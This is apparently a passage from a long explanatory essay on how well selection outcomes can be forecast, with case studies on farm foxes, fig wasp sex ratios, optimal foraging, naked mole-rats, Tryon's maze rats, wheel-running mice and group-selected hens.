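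Selection for muscle in beef cattle favored variants that disable the myostatin gene. Animals with these variants are "double-muscled", but they are less fertile, births are more difficult and fewer calves survive. In sheep, a different gene, callipyge, produces a similar build. A 1997 study found none of those harmful effects in callipyge sheep, though their meat is less tender. A breeder who knew only that selection favored muscular animals could not have predicted which side effects would follow.

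Some of the damage came from inbreeding and had little to do with covariances between traits. Artificial insemination let breeders use a few outstanding bulls very heavily, and the resulting inbreeding spread several genetic defects and reduced fertility. Lande's equation would not have predicted this from the gradients on milk yield, because the damage came from how many bulls the breeders used.

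Breeders were also slow to see the problems because they selected for traits that were easy to record. Growth is easy to measure and fairly heritable. Fertility has a low heritability because the environment affects it so much, and health is often expensive to record. Selection on growth therefore made visible progress while fertility and health received little attention. Similarly, the Dekalb breeders counted eggs from hens caged alone, so they could not see whether the hens would peck each other.

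### The farm foxes

Before he began breeding, the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev predicted that selecting animals for tameness alone would also change their appearance and reproduction. Charles Darwin had noticed that domestic animals of many species share traits that are rare in the wild, such as patchy coats, floppy ears and breeding outside a fixed season. Biologists now call these traits the domestication syndrome. Belyaev thought that all of them came from selection for tameness, because the genes that control hormones and brain chemistry affect both how an animal reacts to people and how it develops in the womb.

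He began testing this on silver foxes in 1959. *Early Canid Domestication* (Trut, 1999) describes the first 40 years. The founders were 30 males and 100 females, mostly from a fur farm in Estonia. An experimenter offered each pup food by hand while trying to stroke it, and repeated the test every month until the pup was six or seven months old. In later years, only about 4 or 5% of the males and 20% of the females became parents. The researchers didn't train the foxes and limited their contact with people, so that any change would be genetic. Breeding and foster experiments had suggested that about 35% of the variation in the foxes' defensive reactions was genetic.

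Selection made the foxes much tamer. By the sixth generation the researchers had to add a new top tameness class for foxes that whimpered for attention and licked people like dogs. These foxes made up 18% of pups by the tenth generation, 35% by the twentieth and 70 to 80% by 1999. Levels of corticosteroids, which are stress hormones, fell to slightly more than half of the control group's after 12 generations and halved again by generations 28 to 30.

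White patches appeared in the eighth to tenth generations, followed by floppy ears and curled tails. After 15 to 20 generations, some foxes had short legs and tails or misaligned jaws. Trut also reports that the tame foxes matured about a month earlier and had one more pup per litter. Belyaev's team had expected the foxes to breed all year round, but only a few females mated out of season, and none of their pups from those matings survived to adulthood.

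Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019) argued in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* that Belyaev's foxes were not wild to begin with, contrary to the usual account that he turned wild foxes into something like dogs in ten generations. Their ancestors came from fur farms on Prince Edward Island in eastern Canada, where people had bred foxes since the late 1800s. Breeders there deliberately selected white markings, some of the adults had floppy ears, and photographs show foxes resting calmly in people's arms. Belyaev and Trut had both said that the founders were farmed, and Trut added that they were already tamer than wild foxes. Genetic evidence supports the Canadian origin. Rando, Alexander and colleagues (2024), in *Missing history of a modern domesticate*, which Trut co-wrote, found only North American maternal lineages in 369 farm foxes, most of them consistent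 with eastern Canada.

An older origin for the white spots does not by itself refute Belyaev, because selection for tameness could still have made an existing trait more common. Lord and colleagues therefore also compared how often the traits occurred in the selected and unselected foxes.

| Trait | Selected foxes | Unselected foxes | Reported earlier on Prince Edward Island |
|---|---|---|---|
| White spotting | 12% | 1% | Yes |
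| Curled tail | 9% | 1% | Unknown |
| Brown mottling | 0.45% | 0.09% | Yes |
| Ears slow to rise | 0.23% | 0.17% | Yes |

Floppy ears were almost as rare in the tame foxes as in the others. The differences in spotting and tails are large, but both populations descended from small groups of founders, and Lord and colleagues argue that genetic drift could have produced even large differences. They also found no evidence that the tamer foxes within the selected population were more likely to have the other traits. In rats selected for tameness, researchers traced the genes and found that white spotting was not associated with reduced fear.

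Tameness may have affected breeding directly, which would explain the changes in reproduction more simply than a change in the genes that control development. Chronic stress suppresses breeding in captivity, and an early study from the fox project reported that less fearful foxes bred earlier, but stopped doing so if they became more fearful with age. The two accounts also disagree about litters, with Lord and colleagues reporting no increase in fecundity.

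Other researchers were divided over the critique. In The New York Times' *Why Are These Foxes Tame?* (2019), the geneticist Anna Kukekova called it oversimplified. She said that old photographs were not scientific evidence, and that Belyaev's foxes sought out people in a way nobody had shown in the Canadian foxes. The biologist Adam Wilkins thought the paper was "deeply flawed" because a syndrome can include somewhat different traits in different species. Marcelo Sánchez-Villagra, who studies domestication, agreed with Lord and colleagues that there is no universal set of traits.

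In *Defining the Domestication Syndrome*, Wright and colleagues (2020) accepted some of the points about the foxes but considered the criteria for the syndrome too strict. They proposed defining it by appearance and behavior, without requiring a common cause, and pointed to shared changes in body size, brain size and color. In *Brain Size Does Not Rescue Domestication Syndrome*, Lord, Larson and Karlsson replied that many of the comparisons used the wrong wild animals. For example, one study compared domestic horses with Przewalski's horses, which later turned out to descend from domestic ones.

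The looser definition may well describe domestic animals better, but it is less useful for forecasting. A breeder selecting for tameness needs to know whether tameness will cause the other changes, and a list of traits that domestic species share doesn't show this. *The domestication of the larynx* defends Belyaev's reading by citing a repeat of the experiment with wild-caught rats, in which behavior, physiology and brain chemistry changed. Those changes support the part of his hypothesis about hormones more than the part about coats and ears.

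### Measuring the covariances

Belyaev's rule for choosing parents was unusually simple, but it did not determine whether the foxes would become spotted. To forecast that with Lande's equation, he would have needed the genetic covariance between tameness and spotting. He could have estimated it before the experiment by scoring unselected foxes for both traits and checking whether the relatives of calm foxes had more white fur. Because spotting was so rare in unselected foxes, this would have taken a great many animals.

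The number of quantities to estimate grows quickly with the number of traits. A G matrix for two traits contains three different numbers, two variances and a covariance. For the 16 mustard traits it contains 136, of which 120 are covariances. Zu and colleagues could distinguish 101 of those 120 from zero in the control line, but they estimated covariances much less precisely than variances. A forecaster also has to decide in advance which traits to measure, and the equation does not show whether one has been left out.

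## Predicting behavior from what would be optimal

Biologists who study behavior usually predict that animals will do whatever would leave them the most descendants, without estimating a G matrix. *Foraging Theory Up, Down, and Sideways* (Stephens 1988) divides such an optimality model into a decision, a currency and constraints. The decision is the choice the animal faces, such as which prey to attack. The currency is the score for each option, ideally fitness but more often something easier to measure, such as energy gained per minute. The constraints are the limits on what the animal can do, such as how long it needs to open a mussel. The modeler calculates which option scores highest within the constraints and predicts that the animal will choose it.

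When the best option depends on what others are doing, the modeler looks for an unbeatable strategy, one that no individual can improve on by switching if everyone else follows it.

An optimality model doesn't include genes. The modeler assumes that the population had the heritable variation it needed and has been under similar selection long enough to reach the best option. The model therefore predicts the outcome of evolution but not its speed, so it suits old, stable selection pressures better than a breeder's new rule.

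The method's best-known successes are predictions of the sex ratio, the share of offspring that are sons. According to *The quantitative genetic basis of sex ratio variation in Nasonia vitripennis*, biologists have predicted sex-ratio patterns in organisms from single-celled parasites to plants and animals, though they know much less about the genes involved.

### Hamilton's sex ratios

Most animals produce roughly equal numbers of sons and daughters. If sons were scarce, each son would find more mates, so parents with extra sons would have more grandchildren until the shortage disappeared. In 1967 William Hamilton pointed out that this argument fails when brothers compete with each other for mates, which biologists call local mate competition. Suppose a few mothers lay their eggs in one place, and the offspring mate there before the daughters leave. If only one mother lays there and she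 produces equal numbers, most of her sons are unnecessary, because a few could have mated with all her daughters.

Now suppose two mothers share the place and lay 100 eggs each. Count a mother's success as her daughters plus the females that her sons mate with. If the other mother lays 25 sons, the first mother does best by laying 25 too:

| Sons she lays | Her daughters | Females her sons mate with | Total |
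|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 47 | 137 |
| 25 | 75 | 75 | 150 |
| 50 | 50 | 83 | 133 |

For n mothers, let one lay a share x of sons while the others lay a share r. Per egg, her success is

(1 − x) + [x ÷ (x + (n − 1)r)] × [(1 − x) + (n − 1)(1 − r)]

The first term is her daughters. The second is her sons' share of all the sons, multiplied by the number of females available. The share r is unbeatable if she gains nothing by moving x slightly away from it, and solving for that gives

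r = (n − 1) ÷ (2n)

The predicted share of sons is 25% for two mothers and 40% for five, and it approaches 50% as the number of mothers grows. For a lone mother the formula gives zero, which Hamilton took to mean just enough sons to mate with all her daughters.

In wasps, fertilized eggs become daughters and unfertilized eggs become sons, so a mother can control the sex of each egg. Inbreeding makes daughters more valuable to her, because a female who mates with her brother is more closely related than usual to her daughters but not to her sons, who have no father. To allow for this, biologists multiply the formula by (1 + F) ÷ (1 + 2F), where F is the inbreeding coefficient, the probability that a female's two copies of a gene both descend from the same copy in a recent ancestor.

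Researchers often estimate F as 1 ÷ (4nₕ − 3), where nₕ is the harmonic mean number of mothers sharing a place. This kind of average gives small groups more weight, because siblings mate more often in them. If nₕ is 2, then F is 0.2, and two mothers should each lay

1/4 × 1.2/1.4 = 3/14

or about 21% sons.

### Tests on fig wasps

The wasps that pollinate figs are well suited to testing this theory. One or a few mothers squeeze into a fig through a tiny opening, often losing their wings, and lay their eggs singly in its flowers. In many species the mothers die inside, so a researcher can count them later. Their sons mate inside the fig and chew a hole through its wall, and the daughters leave through the hole to find other figs.

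Frank (1985), in *Hierarchical selection theory and sex ratios. II*, found strong support for the predicted direction, but the wasps consistently laid a smaller share of sons than existing models predicted. More realistic assumptions brought the predictions much closer to the data. However, he made these changes after seeing the data and wrote that claiming a close match would take further work.

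*Pollinating fig wasps' simple solutions to complex sex ratio problems* (Greeff and Kjellberg, 2022) reviewed 36 data sets on 25 species. The wasps laid mostly daughters, and the share of sons usually rose with the number of mothers. The share fell in only two of the 33 data sets that covered figs with two mothers.

The exact ratios matched less well. With two mothers, the share of sons was below the prediction in 16 of 24 species, by an average of 1.5 percentage points. With three mothers, it was below the prediction in 17 of 20 species, by an average of 4.3 points. These errors are small compared with those of many forecasts from the breeder's equation, but they are mostly in the same direction, so the model probably leaves something out. The theory also predicts what each mother will do, but most studies average over many mothers, and an average can match the prediction even if few individual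 mothers do.

### Laying sons first

By killing fig wasp mothers at different times after they entered a fig, researchers have found that the wasps lay mostly sons first and then mostly daughters. This order adjusts the sex ratio automatically. Suppose a mother lays 20 sons before any daughters. If she is alone and lays 180 eggs, 11% are sons. If interference from another wasp limits her to 100 eggs, 20% are sons. The ratio shifts in the direction Hamilton predicted even though she has not counted the other mothers.

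In *Non-quantitative adjustment of offspring sex ratios in pollinating fig wasps*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2015) concluded from experiments on five species in China that this interference, rather than any adjustment by the mothers, raised the share of sons. But Greeff and Kjellberg found that in about half of the species studied, mothers also lay more sons when they share a fig. In two species, the first mother laid more sons even when the second wasp could not produce offspring because experimenters had cut off her egg-laying organ or irradiated her. Mothers of a third species also respond to wasps of another species, which is a mistake because the two broods don't compete for mates. The mothers seem to respond to a proxy, the presence of a similar wasp.

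*Nasonia vitripennis*, a wasp that lays its eggs on other insects, also appears to use simple information. *Facultative sex ratio adjustment in natural populations of wasps*, by Burton-Chellew, Koevoets and colleagues, used genetic markers to work out which mother had laid which eggs in the wild. The sex ratio of a mother's offspring on a host depended on her share of the eggs there. The number of mothers in the area and their relatedness had no direct effect. This fits an extension of Hamilton's theory in which a mother with few eggs should lay mostly sons, because they will compete mainly with other mothers' sons.

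In ordinary figs, Hamilton's formula and the sons-first rule predict similar changes, so field data can't easily distinguish them. But in unnaturally crowded figs, mothers lay so few eggs that most of the brood is male. The formula never predicts more than 50% males, so someone who knew the sons-first rule would have made a better prediction. Natural selection may still have shaped the laying order. It occurs in three groups of fig wasps whose last common ancestor lived more than 70 million years ago, and Greeff and Kjellberg suggest that selection acts on how quickly mothers switch from sons to daughters, and that the sex ratio follows from this.

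### Why large payoffs predict better

The fitness payoffs help explain why the theory predicts the direction more reliably than the exact number. Greeff and Kjellberg calculated these payoffs for wasps with F = 0.2. In a population where every other mother lays half sons, a lone mother who lays 10% sons sends out 90 daughters per 100 eggs instead of 50, which raises her fitness by 80%. Even laying 3/14 sons would raise it by 57%. With two mothers in the fig, the gain from laying 3/14 sons is 23%.

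Fine adjustments add much less fitness. In a fig with two mothers, precisely controlling the number of sons raises fitness by only about 1% over leaving each egg's sex to chance. If each mother lays 210 eggs, the best number of sons is 45, but anything from 42 to 48 gives at least 99.9% of the maximum fitness.

Selection can act on differences this small in a large population if the best number of sons stays the same for long enough, but in figs it keeps changing. If the other mother lays 199 eggs, 50 of them sons, the best number is 44, and any number from 40 to 47 does nearly as well. The number of eggs a wasp can lay also varies with her rivals and the fig.

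A forecaster should therefore be more confident about "mostly daughters" than about "45 sons". Predictions are also less reliable for situations the animals rarely meet, because selection has little chance to improve behavior in them. Larger groups of mothers are uncommon in many species, which might be why the error was larger with three mothers than with two.

### Optimal foraging

Optimality models of feeding usually assume that animals maximize their energy intake per unit of time. In the standard diet model, a predator meets different kinds of prey one at a time and either attacks or moves on. Suppose a crab gets 10 units of energy from a large mussel that takes 5 minutes to open, and 2 units from a small one that takes 4 minutes. If it searches for T minutes between large mussels and eats only those, it gains 10 ÷ (T + 5) units per minute. A small mussel yields only 0.5 units per minute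 while the crab opens it. The crab should therefore ignore small mussels if T is below 15 minutes, however common they are, and eat every one it meets if T is above 15.

*The Effects of a Competitor on the Foraging Behaviour* describes a classic experiment in which shore crabs with an unlimited supply of mussels chose sizes close to the predicted best. When those sizes ran out, the crabs took less valuable mussels, both larger and smaller.

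Tests of the all-or-nothing rule have had mixed results. In *Are great tits (Parus major) really optimal foragers?*, Berec, Krivan and Berec (2003) offered birds two kinds of mealworm on a conveyor belt, in random order and at four rates. The birds ate the more profitable kind in 95% of cases, as predicted. But in 77% of cases, their consumption of the poorer kind was statistically indistinguishable from always attacking it, which the model predicts only when good prey are scarce enough.

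Sih and Christensen reviewed the tests of diet theory in 2001. According to *Predators feeding on behaviourally responsive prey* (Lima, Mitchell and Roth, 2003), they concluded that the theory explains the basic diet of many predators, but perhaps not of those that hunt mobile prey. *Increasing availability of palatable prey induces predator-dependence and increases predation* gives Sih and Christensen's two explanations. First, researchers often time how long a predator handles its prey after catching it but leave out the chase, which makes fast prey look more profitable than they are. Second, a predator's diet may depend more on which animals it can catch than on which it chooses.

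A second model, the marginal value theorem, predicts when an animal should leave a patch of food. A bird picking berries from a bush finds them more slowly as the bush empties. To maximize its intake, it should leave when its rate there falls to the average for the whole habitat, with travel time included in that average. If the bushes are farther apart, the average is lower, so the bird should stay longer at each one.

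Animals often use rich patches more than poor ones, as the theorem predicts, but they rarely leave at the predicted moment. *State dependent behavior and the Marginal Value Theorem* (Nonacs, 2001) surveyed 26 studies that showed whether animals left too early or too late. Behavior matched the numerical prediction in only three. Animals mostly stayed too long in 19 studies, mostly left too soon in two, and did both about equally in the other two. The paper lists seven more studies that contradicted the theorem without showing the direction of the error, which makes three matches in 33 studies.

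Nonacs argued that if the theorem were merely imprecise, its errors would go in both directions. He thought it left out predators, hunger and the search for mates. To test this, he simulated animals that did whatever was best for their survival or reproduction, given their current energy reserves. In his main scenario, a patch became safer the longer an animal had been there without meeting a predator, and each move to a new patch carried a 5% risk of death. The simulated animals consistently stayed longer than the theorem predicted.

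### Can a modeler explain away any failure?

Nonacs built his model after seeing that animals overstay. If they had left too early, another modeler might have found a constraint to explain that too. Gould and Lewontin made a similar complaint about adaptive explanations in general, and *Eight reasons why optimal foraging theory is a complete waste of time* (Pierce and Ollason 1987) rejected the whole approach. Such explanations are easy to generate. Greeff and Kjellberg list eleven possible reasons why fig wasp mothers lay too many daughters, and they could dismiss only four as unlikely.

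Defenders of optimality models reply that each experiment tests a particular set of options, payoffs and constraints, not whether animals are optimal. If the prediction fails, they say, the researcher should reject that set and try another, as in any other science. This is reasonable if researchers can measure the new constraint separately and the revised model predicts results that nobody used to build it. Pursuit time meets the first condition because researchers can time a chase, and so does the energy that animals use while foraging. The online textbook chapter *Optimal Foraging* describes a 1977 experiment in which great tits stayed in patches longer than the simple model predicted. Including the energy the birds used made the fit much better.

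A constraint measured in one species may not apply to others. In one fig wasp, 23% of male larvae died compared with 4% of females, which could explain why researchers counted too few adult sons. In another species, female larvae were more likely to die. Constraints can also reverse a prediction. In the model by Lima and colleagues, prey become more watchful as a predator attacks their kind more often. If the predator has to stalk them, it can do best by always preferring the prey that would otherwise be less profitable.

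The reply defends optimality models well as a research method, but it doesn't help much with forecasting. Someone who knows only the selection pressure has to guess the constraints, and biologists discovered many of them because an earlier forecast had failed. A forecaster could still use the errors without explaining them, by taking the theorem's answer and predicting a somewhat longer stay, much like the running correction to the breeder's equation. That rule comes from existing studies, so it needs testing on new ones.

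### Alexander's eusocial mammal

Richard Alexander predicted a eusocial vertebrate, with workers that do not breed. If he did so before he knew about the naked mole-rat, the prediction is harder to dismiss as an adjustment to known results. Hamilton had linked eusociality in ants, bees and wasps to the unusually close relatedness of sisters. In 1974 Alexander argued that parental care, and the opportunity it gives parents to turn their offspring into helpers, mattered more. His critics replied that birds and mammals care for their young too, so some of them should also be eusocial. Alexander responded by working out what such an animal would be like.

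The biologist Stanton Braude recounts the reasoning in *The Predictive Power of Evolutionary Biology and the Discovery of Eusociality* (National Center for Science Education, 1997). A large colony needs a safe, expandable nest near plenty of food. Termites find this inside logs, but few logs could hold a colony of vertebrates, so the animal should live underground and would probably be a rodent. It should eat large tubers, because scattered roots and grubs favor animals that forage alone. Plants grow large tubers in tropical regions with a dry season, and hard clay would keep out digging predators, so the likely habitat was the open woodland or scrub of Africa. The animal's main predator should be something like a snake, which can enter the burrow but can be stopped by one or a few defenders.

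Alexander presented this 12-part description in lectures at seven American universities in 1975 and 1976. At one of them, the mammalogist Terry Vaughan told him that it perfectly described the naked mole-rat and suggested he contact Jennifer Jarvis, who studied the species. In Science News' *Naked and Not*, Jarvis recalls being puzzled that she never caught a breeding female and that her captive animals fought constantly. While corresponding with Alexander, she realized that each colony had a single queen, who was almost always the last to enter a trap. She published the finding in 1981 and found queens in the wild a year later.

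Braude cites no written version of the description from before the lectures, so the evidence for what Alexander said is mainly later recollections, which agree on the main point. Gadagkar (2021), in *The Unlikely Stardom of the Naked Mole Rat*, remembers that people used to ask researchers like him, who studied social insects, why no vertebrate was eusocial. But only the animal's social system was unknown to everyone, because Vaughan could not have recognized the animal unless biologists already knew about its burrows and habitat. The burrows and habitat count as predictions only if Alexander didn't know about them, and according to Braude he had no idea that such a mammal existed.

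The description also contains fewer than 12 independent predictions. For example, most mammals that live underground and eat tubers in dry parts of Africa are likely to be rodents. One part needs qualifying, because *Surprisingly long survival of premature conclusions about naked mole-rat biology* (Braude, Holtze and colleagues, 2021) points out that naked mole-rats sometimes travel more than 2 km above ground to find a new home. The word "eusocial" is also open to dispute. According to *The naked truth*, the strictest definitions exclude naked mole-rats because their workers don't form specialized castes before maturity, although fewer than 1% of individuals bred in laboratory studies.

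Alexander also didn't say how likely such an animal was to exist, so a failure to find one would hardly have proved him wrong. The Damaraland mole-rat provides some further support. It also lives underground in dry parts of Africa, eats tubers and has a breeding queen, and it seems to have evolved this way of life separately. Members of its colonies are only about as closely related as members of an ordinary mammal family, which fits Alexander's emphasis on living conditions over unusual relatedness. Other African mole-rats are solitary, or social without being eusocial. Checking how many of them live in the conditions he described would show how often those conditions fail to produce a eusocial animal.

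## Which motive or ability lies behind a selected behavior

Suppose a breeder selects rats that make few wrong turns in a maze. A rat may do well because it learns quickly, badly wants the food at the end, or isn't frightened by the maze. The breeder sees only the number of errors, so rats that do well for any of these reasons become parents.

If someone could measure these causes separately, Lande's equation would predict how much each one changes. Suppose a rat's error score is the sum of three independent contributions, from slow learning, weak appetite and fear, with genetic variances of 5, 3 and 2. Selection for a lower total acts equally on all three, so each falls in proportion to its genetic variance. If the selected line averages 10 fewer errors, about 5 of the 10 come from faster learning, 3 from greater appetite and 2 from less fear. In a maze where the rats swim to safety instead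 of running to food, the 3-error improvement from greater appetite should disappear.

These proportions depend on how the founding animals differ, which the selection rule doesn't specify. If all the founders had inherited equally strong appetites, appetite would not change. The breeder would see errors fall in both cases. Similarly, a fig wasp can produce the same sex ratio in her brood whether she responds to her rivals or simply lays her sons first.

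### Tryon's maze rats

In 1924 the psychologist Edward Tolman proposed using selection to find out which separate abilities maze learning involves. He thought that working out how many genes affected maze learning, and how rats inherited them, would also reveal those abilities (McClearn, 1962, *The Inheritance of Behavior*). He bred from the 18 best and the 18 worst learners of 82 rats. Fuller and Thompson (1960) report in *Behavior Genetics* that the offspring of the good learners averaged 6.2 errors and those of the poor learners 15.7, but a generation later the gap had narrowed, with averages of 10.5 and 14.4. Tolman suspected that inbreeding had harmed the rats and that his maze measured them unreliably.

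He then helped build a maze that recorded errors automatically, and his colleague Tryon used it to start again. In *Individual Differences*, Tryon (1942) describes running 142 unselected rats through a maze with 17 blind alleys, once a day for 19 days, with food at the end. A rat's score was the total number of times it entered a blind alley. These scores had a reliability of 0.99, where 1 is perfectly consistent. In every generation, Tryon bred the rats that made the fewest errors together, and likewise the rats that made the most.

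The two lines hardly differed at first. By the seventh generation, the worst rats in the "bright" line made about as many errors as the best rats in the "dull" line. The lines then stopped diverging, although the rats within each line still varied considerably.

In 1963 Robert Rosenthal and Kermit Fode told students that some ordinary rats were maze-bright and others maze-dull, and the students' rats then differed slightly in performance. *Tryon's Rat Experiment*, an online overview, argues that Tryon's expectations could not have produced his result in the same way, because nobody handled the rats during a run and the difference between his lines was far larger. Crosses between the two lines had intermediate scores, which also supports a genetic explanation.

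Tryon tested how good maze runners found their way. Once a group of rats had learned the maze, their ranking barely changed when he turned off the lights or when he removed four of the 17 sections. He concluded that the good runners had formed a general sense of direction and distance in the maze, rather than relying on sight or a memorized chain of movements. These tests did not address hunger or fear.

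Anyone who read the data from unselected rats could have forecast that the bright line would be good at mazes and ordinary at other kinds of learning. Errors in Tryon's maze correlated 0.77 with errors in a second maze of similar design. But researchers at Stanford had found correlations of about zero between maze learning and learning to open a box or to choose between a light and a dark path. Tryon concluded from these results that rats have many separate learning abilities and no general one.

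### Searle's test battery

In 1949 the psychologist Lloyd Searle tested rats from the two lines on 30 measures, which covered learning for food, learning to escape from water, activity and signs of fear. On three of the five maze measures, the dull rats did as well as the bright ones or better. The table combines the accounts by McClearn and by Fuller and Thompson.

| Searle's tests | Bright line | Dull line |
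|---|---|---|
| Learning for food | Better | Worse |
| Learning to escape from water | Worse | Better |
| Motivation for food | Strong | Not especially strong |
| Activity in the maze | Higher | Lower |
| Activity in a running wheel | Lower | Higher |
| Source of fear | Open spaces | Mechanical parts of the apparatus |

Searle also compared each rat's whole pattern of scores with every other rat's. The average correlation was 0.59 between bright rats, 0.53 between dull rats, and −0.19 between rats from different lines. Although Tryon had selected on only one number, the two lines differed in many ways.

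The tests ruled out the idea that the bright rats were better learners in general, but left several other explanations open. Hunger probably helped the bright rats, though it can't be the whole explanation, because Tryon told Fuller and Thompson that drastically changing the rats' motivation did not remove the difference. Fear may have contributed too. Tryon's automatic maze removed the human observer, but its mechanical parts may have frightened some rats and made them do badly.

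A difference between the lines may also have nothing to do with maze running. There was only one line of each kind, and McClearn points out that other traits can become associated with the selected one by accident. To check for this, researchers can cross the two lines and breed the hybrids with each other, which reshuffles the genes. Traits associated only by chance should then separate, while traits that depend on the same genes should stay correlated.

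David Krech, Mark Rosenzweig and Edward Bennett tested an explanation from brain chemistry this way. Descendants of the bright rats had higher activity of cholinesterase, an enzyme that breaks down a chemical that carries signals between nerve cells. The researchers proposed that this reflected more efficient signaling, which would help a rat learn. But among the second-generation hybrids, the rats with more enzyme activity made more errors. The researchers also bred rats directly for high or low enzyme activity, and the high-activity line generally learned worse. They then suggested that learning depended on the balance between the enzyme and the chemical it breaks down. Because they had fitted this new hypothesis to the results, it needed its own test.

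Differences in what the rats paid attention to have held up better. In the 1930s Isadore Krechevsky put rats in a box where they could follow either position or light, and neither rule worked consistently. Tryon reports that the bright rats mostly followed position and the dull rats mostly followed light. Markowitz and Becker (1969), in *Superiority of “maze-dull” animals on visual tasks in an automated maze*, tested how well descendants of both lines could tell visual signals apart. The "dull" rats consistently did better, including when the correct signal was switched, and Markowitz and Becker called the traditional labels faulty. Tryon's maze rewarded rats for learning where to turn, which may be why he ended up with one line that was good at this and another that followed light.

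### Changing the selection rule

A breeder can also reduce the number of possible causes of a behavior before selecting for it. W. R. Thompson, who co-wrote *Behavior Genetics*, selected rats by their performance on 24 short problems instead of one long maze. In each problem, the rat had to get around barriers from one corner of a box to the opposite corner. Before scoring the rats, he let them practice on simple problems until they reached a set standard, so that fear and differences in motivation would matter less.

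His lines also separated within a few generations, and later tests found fewer differences in other traits than in Tryon's rats. The bright and dull lines were about equally emotional. The bright rats were somewhat more motivated by food, but that difference could have been due to chance. The lines may still have differed in curiosity, since the dull rats explored more in one of two tests.

Even when hunger and fear are controlled for, an error count can combine different kinds of learning. William Heron's separate selection experiment at Minnesota also produced a bright and a dull line of rats. The dull rats improved with practice, but a closer look at their errors showed that they had only learned not to go back into the same wrong alley. They never learned which alley was correct, and their first choices stayed at about the level of guessing.

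### Mice bred to run

In the 1990s, Theodore Garland and his colleagues began a better-controlled experiment on wheel running in mice. *Artificial Selection for Increased Wheel-Running Behavior in House Mice* (Swallow, Carter and Garland, 1998) describes the design. They started with a varied laboratory stock and divided its descendants into eight closed lines. In four "High Runner" lines, they bred from the male and female that ran the most in each family. In the four control lines, they chose parents without regard to running. Having several lines of each kind makes it easier to distinguish the effects of selection from genetic drift, since drift is unlikely to push all four selected lines the same way.

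Each young adult mouse had a wheel attached to its cage for six days. Only the last two days counted toward selection, which reduced the influence of any initial wariness of the wheel. Food was always available and running earned no extra, so the mice were not running for a food reward. A mouse could still run far either because its body was suited to running or because it wanted to run.

By generation 10, the High Runners ran about 70% farther per day than the controls. Koteja, Garland and colleagues (1999) report in *Behaviour of house mice artificially selected for high levels of voluntary wheel* that in generation 13 the High Runners averaged 10,826 wheel revolutions a day (about 12 km), compared with 4,890 (about 5.5 km) for the controls. Selection stopped increasing their running at about generations 17 to 25. Copes et al. (2015) report in *Effects of voluntary exercise on spontaneous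 physical activity* that the High Runners have since run 2.5 to 3 times as much as the controls.

Daily distance is speed multiplied by time, so selection could have raised either. Koteja, Swallow and colleagues found in *Energy Cost of Wheel Running in House Mice* that the generation 10 mice gained their extra distance mainly by running faster, not by running for longer. The selection rule doesn't imply this, but a forecaster could have used the heritabilities of speed and running time, which Swallow and colleagues estimated before selection started, and the genetic correlation between the two. A mouse may run faster because it is physically fitter or because it is more motivated to run, so the change in speed doesn't show whether motivation changed.

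### Wanting to run or being able to

Researchers can partly separate ability from motivation by making mice exercise hard and measuring their maximal oxygen consumption. If High Runners go farther because their bodies can supply more oxygen, their maximum should be higher. *Does behavior evolve first* (2024) compared many traits of the two groups at generations 20 to 24, when the response to selection was ending. It found no evidence that maximal oxygen consumption or the other measures of performance had diverged, and concluded that the High Runners had evolved mainly through changes in motivation up to that point.

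This is good evidence that better aerobic capacity was not the main cause, though with four lines in each group, a modest difference would be hard to detect. The High Runners had also become smaller, and body mass had responded to selection at least as strongly as running had. A lighter body might make running easier without raising aerobic capacity. The change in mass also counts against the simple theory that behavior evolves first and the body changes later.

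The High Runners' bodies do differ in ways that suit running. Schwartz (2023), *Effects of Genetic Background and Early-Life Exercise on Adult Traits Related to Exercise*, combined 34 studies and found that High Runners have larger hearts and smaller bodies. Later work also found a higher maximal oxygen consumption, with no increase in resting energy use. Both explanations seem to be partly right, and the answer may depend on which generation researchers test.

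Few people would have guessed that some mice bred to run would have "mini-muscles", hind-leg muscles about half the normal size. High Runners with mini-muscles are slower sprinters, whereas the other High Runners are not consistently slower than controls. The genetic evidence also depends on when researchers sample the mice. *Large changes in detected selection signatures after a selection limit in mice* reports that the apparent traces of selection in the mice's DNA changed greatly after the lines had stopped responding to selection.

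Drug experiments provide more direct evidence about motivation. Drugs like Ritalin and cocaine block the reabsorption of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in reward. They reduced the High Runners' intense running but had little effect on the controls. A difference confined to the heart or muscles would not obviously produce this result. The evidence would be stronger if the two groups had been running equally fast beforehand, because a drug might slow any unusually active animal, whatever made it active.

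High Runners may not all have the same motive for running. In the 1999 study by Koteja, Garland and colleagues, selected females spent less time than control females sniffing and biting the cage wire, but selected males did not differ from control males. The researchers suggested that wheel running might have a different motivation or function in each sex, a possible difference that a breeder could not detect by recording only wheel revolutions.

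Comparisons of ability and willingness in other rodents give mixed evidence on whether anyone could have forecast that motivation would change so much. Across ten inbred mouse strains, the ones that ran most on wheels were not generally the ones with the most endurance on a treadmill, which suggests that different genes influence the two traits. But rats bred for high treadmill endurance also choose to run more on wheels than rats bred for low endurance, so selection on ability apparently changed their willingness too.

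Based on the theory of limited resources described earlier, a forecaster would have expected the High Runners to have fewer offspring or shorter lives. UC Riverside (2026) reports that they have neither. The researchers think the mice may simply eat more, because they have always had plenty of food. If so, these effects might still appear when food is short.

### Hens and their cagemates

The rats and mice got their scores alone, but a hen's egg count can depend on the birds around her. Griffing's theory separates the two effects. Let D be the effect of a hen's genes on her own laying and S their effect on the laying of each cagemate. In a cage of n hens, her genes change the cage's total by D + (n − 1)S. If a breeder selects hens on their own egg counts and the cagemates are unrelated, the expected change in average laying in shared cages is proportional to

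var(D) + (n − 1) × cov(D, S)

where var is the genetic variance. Suppose var(D) is 4 and cov(D, S) is −1, so genes that help a hen tend to harm her neighbors. For hens kept alone, the result is 4, and laying rises. With four hens to a cage it is 4 − 3 = 1, so laying still rises, but less. With twelve it is 4 − 11 = −7, and laying falls. (This assumes that a hen affects each cagemate as much in a large cage as in a small one.)

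The Dekalb breeders' rule selected on D. It could change S only as a side effect, if S covaried with D, and egg records from single cages don't show whether it did.

Muir kept or rejected whole families that lived together. Under this rule, the expected change is proportional to

var(D + (n − 1)S)

A variance can't be negative, so the expected laying in such cages can't fall, whatever the relationship between D and S. Housing sisters together strengthens the response because their shared genes make the cages differ more from one another. A forecaster could have predicted from this rule that the family-selected hens would do better in groups, provided the founders had the necessary genetic variation.

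The family-selected hens survived far better than the Dekalb hens in twelve-bird cages, but we can't tell from the death rates exactly what selection on groups changed in the birds. Fewer may have died because they pecked less, or because they were better at avoiding or surviving pecks. The US Department of Agriculture describes the family-selected birds as gentler, which supports the first explanation. They also survived heat better, which suggests that they may be hardier too.

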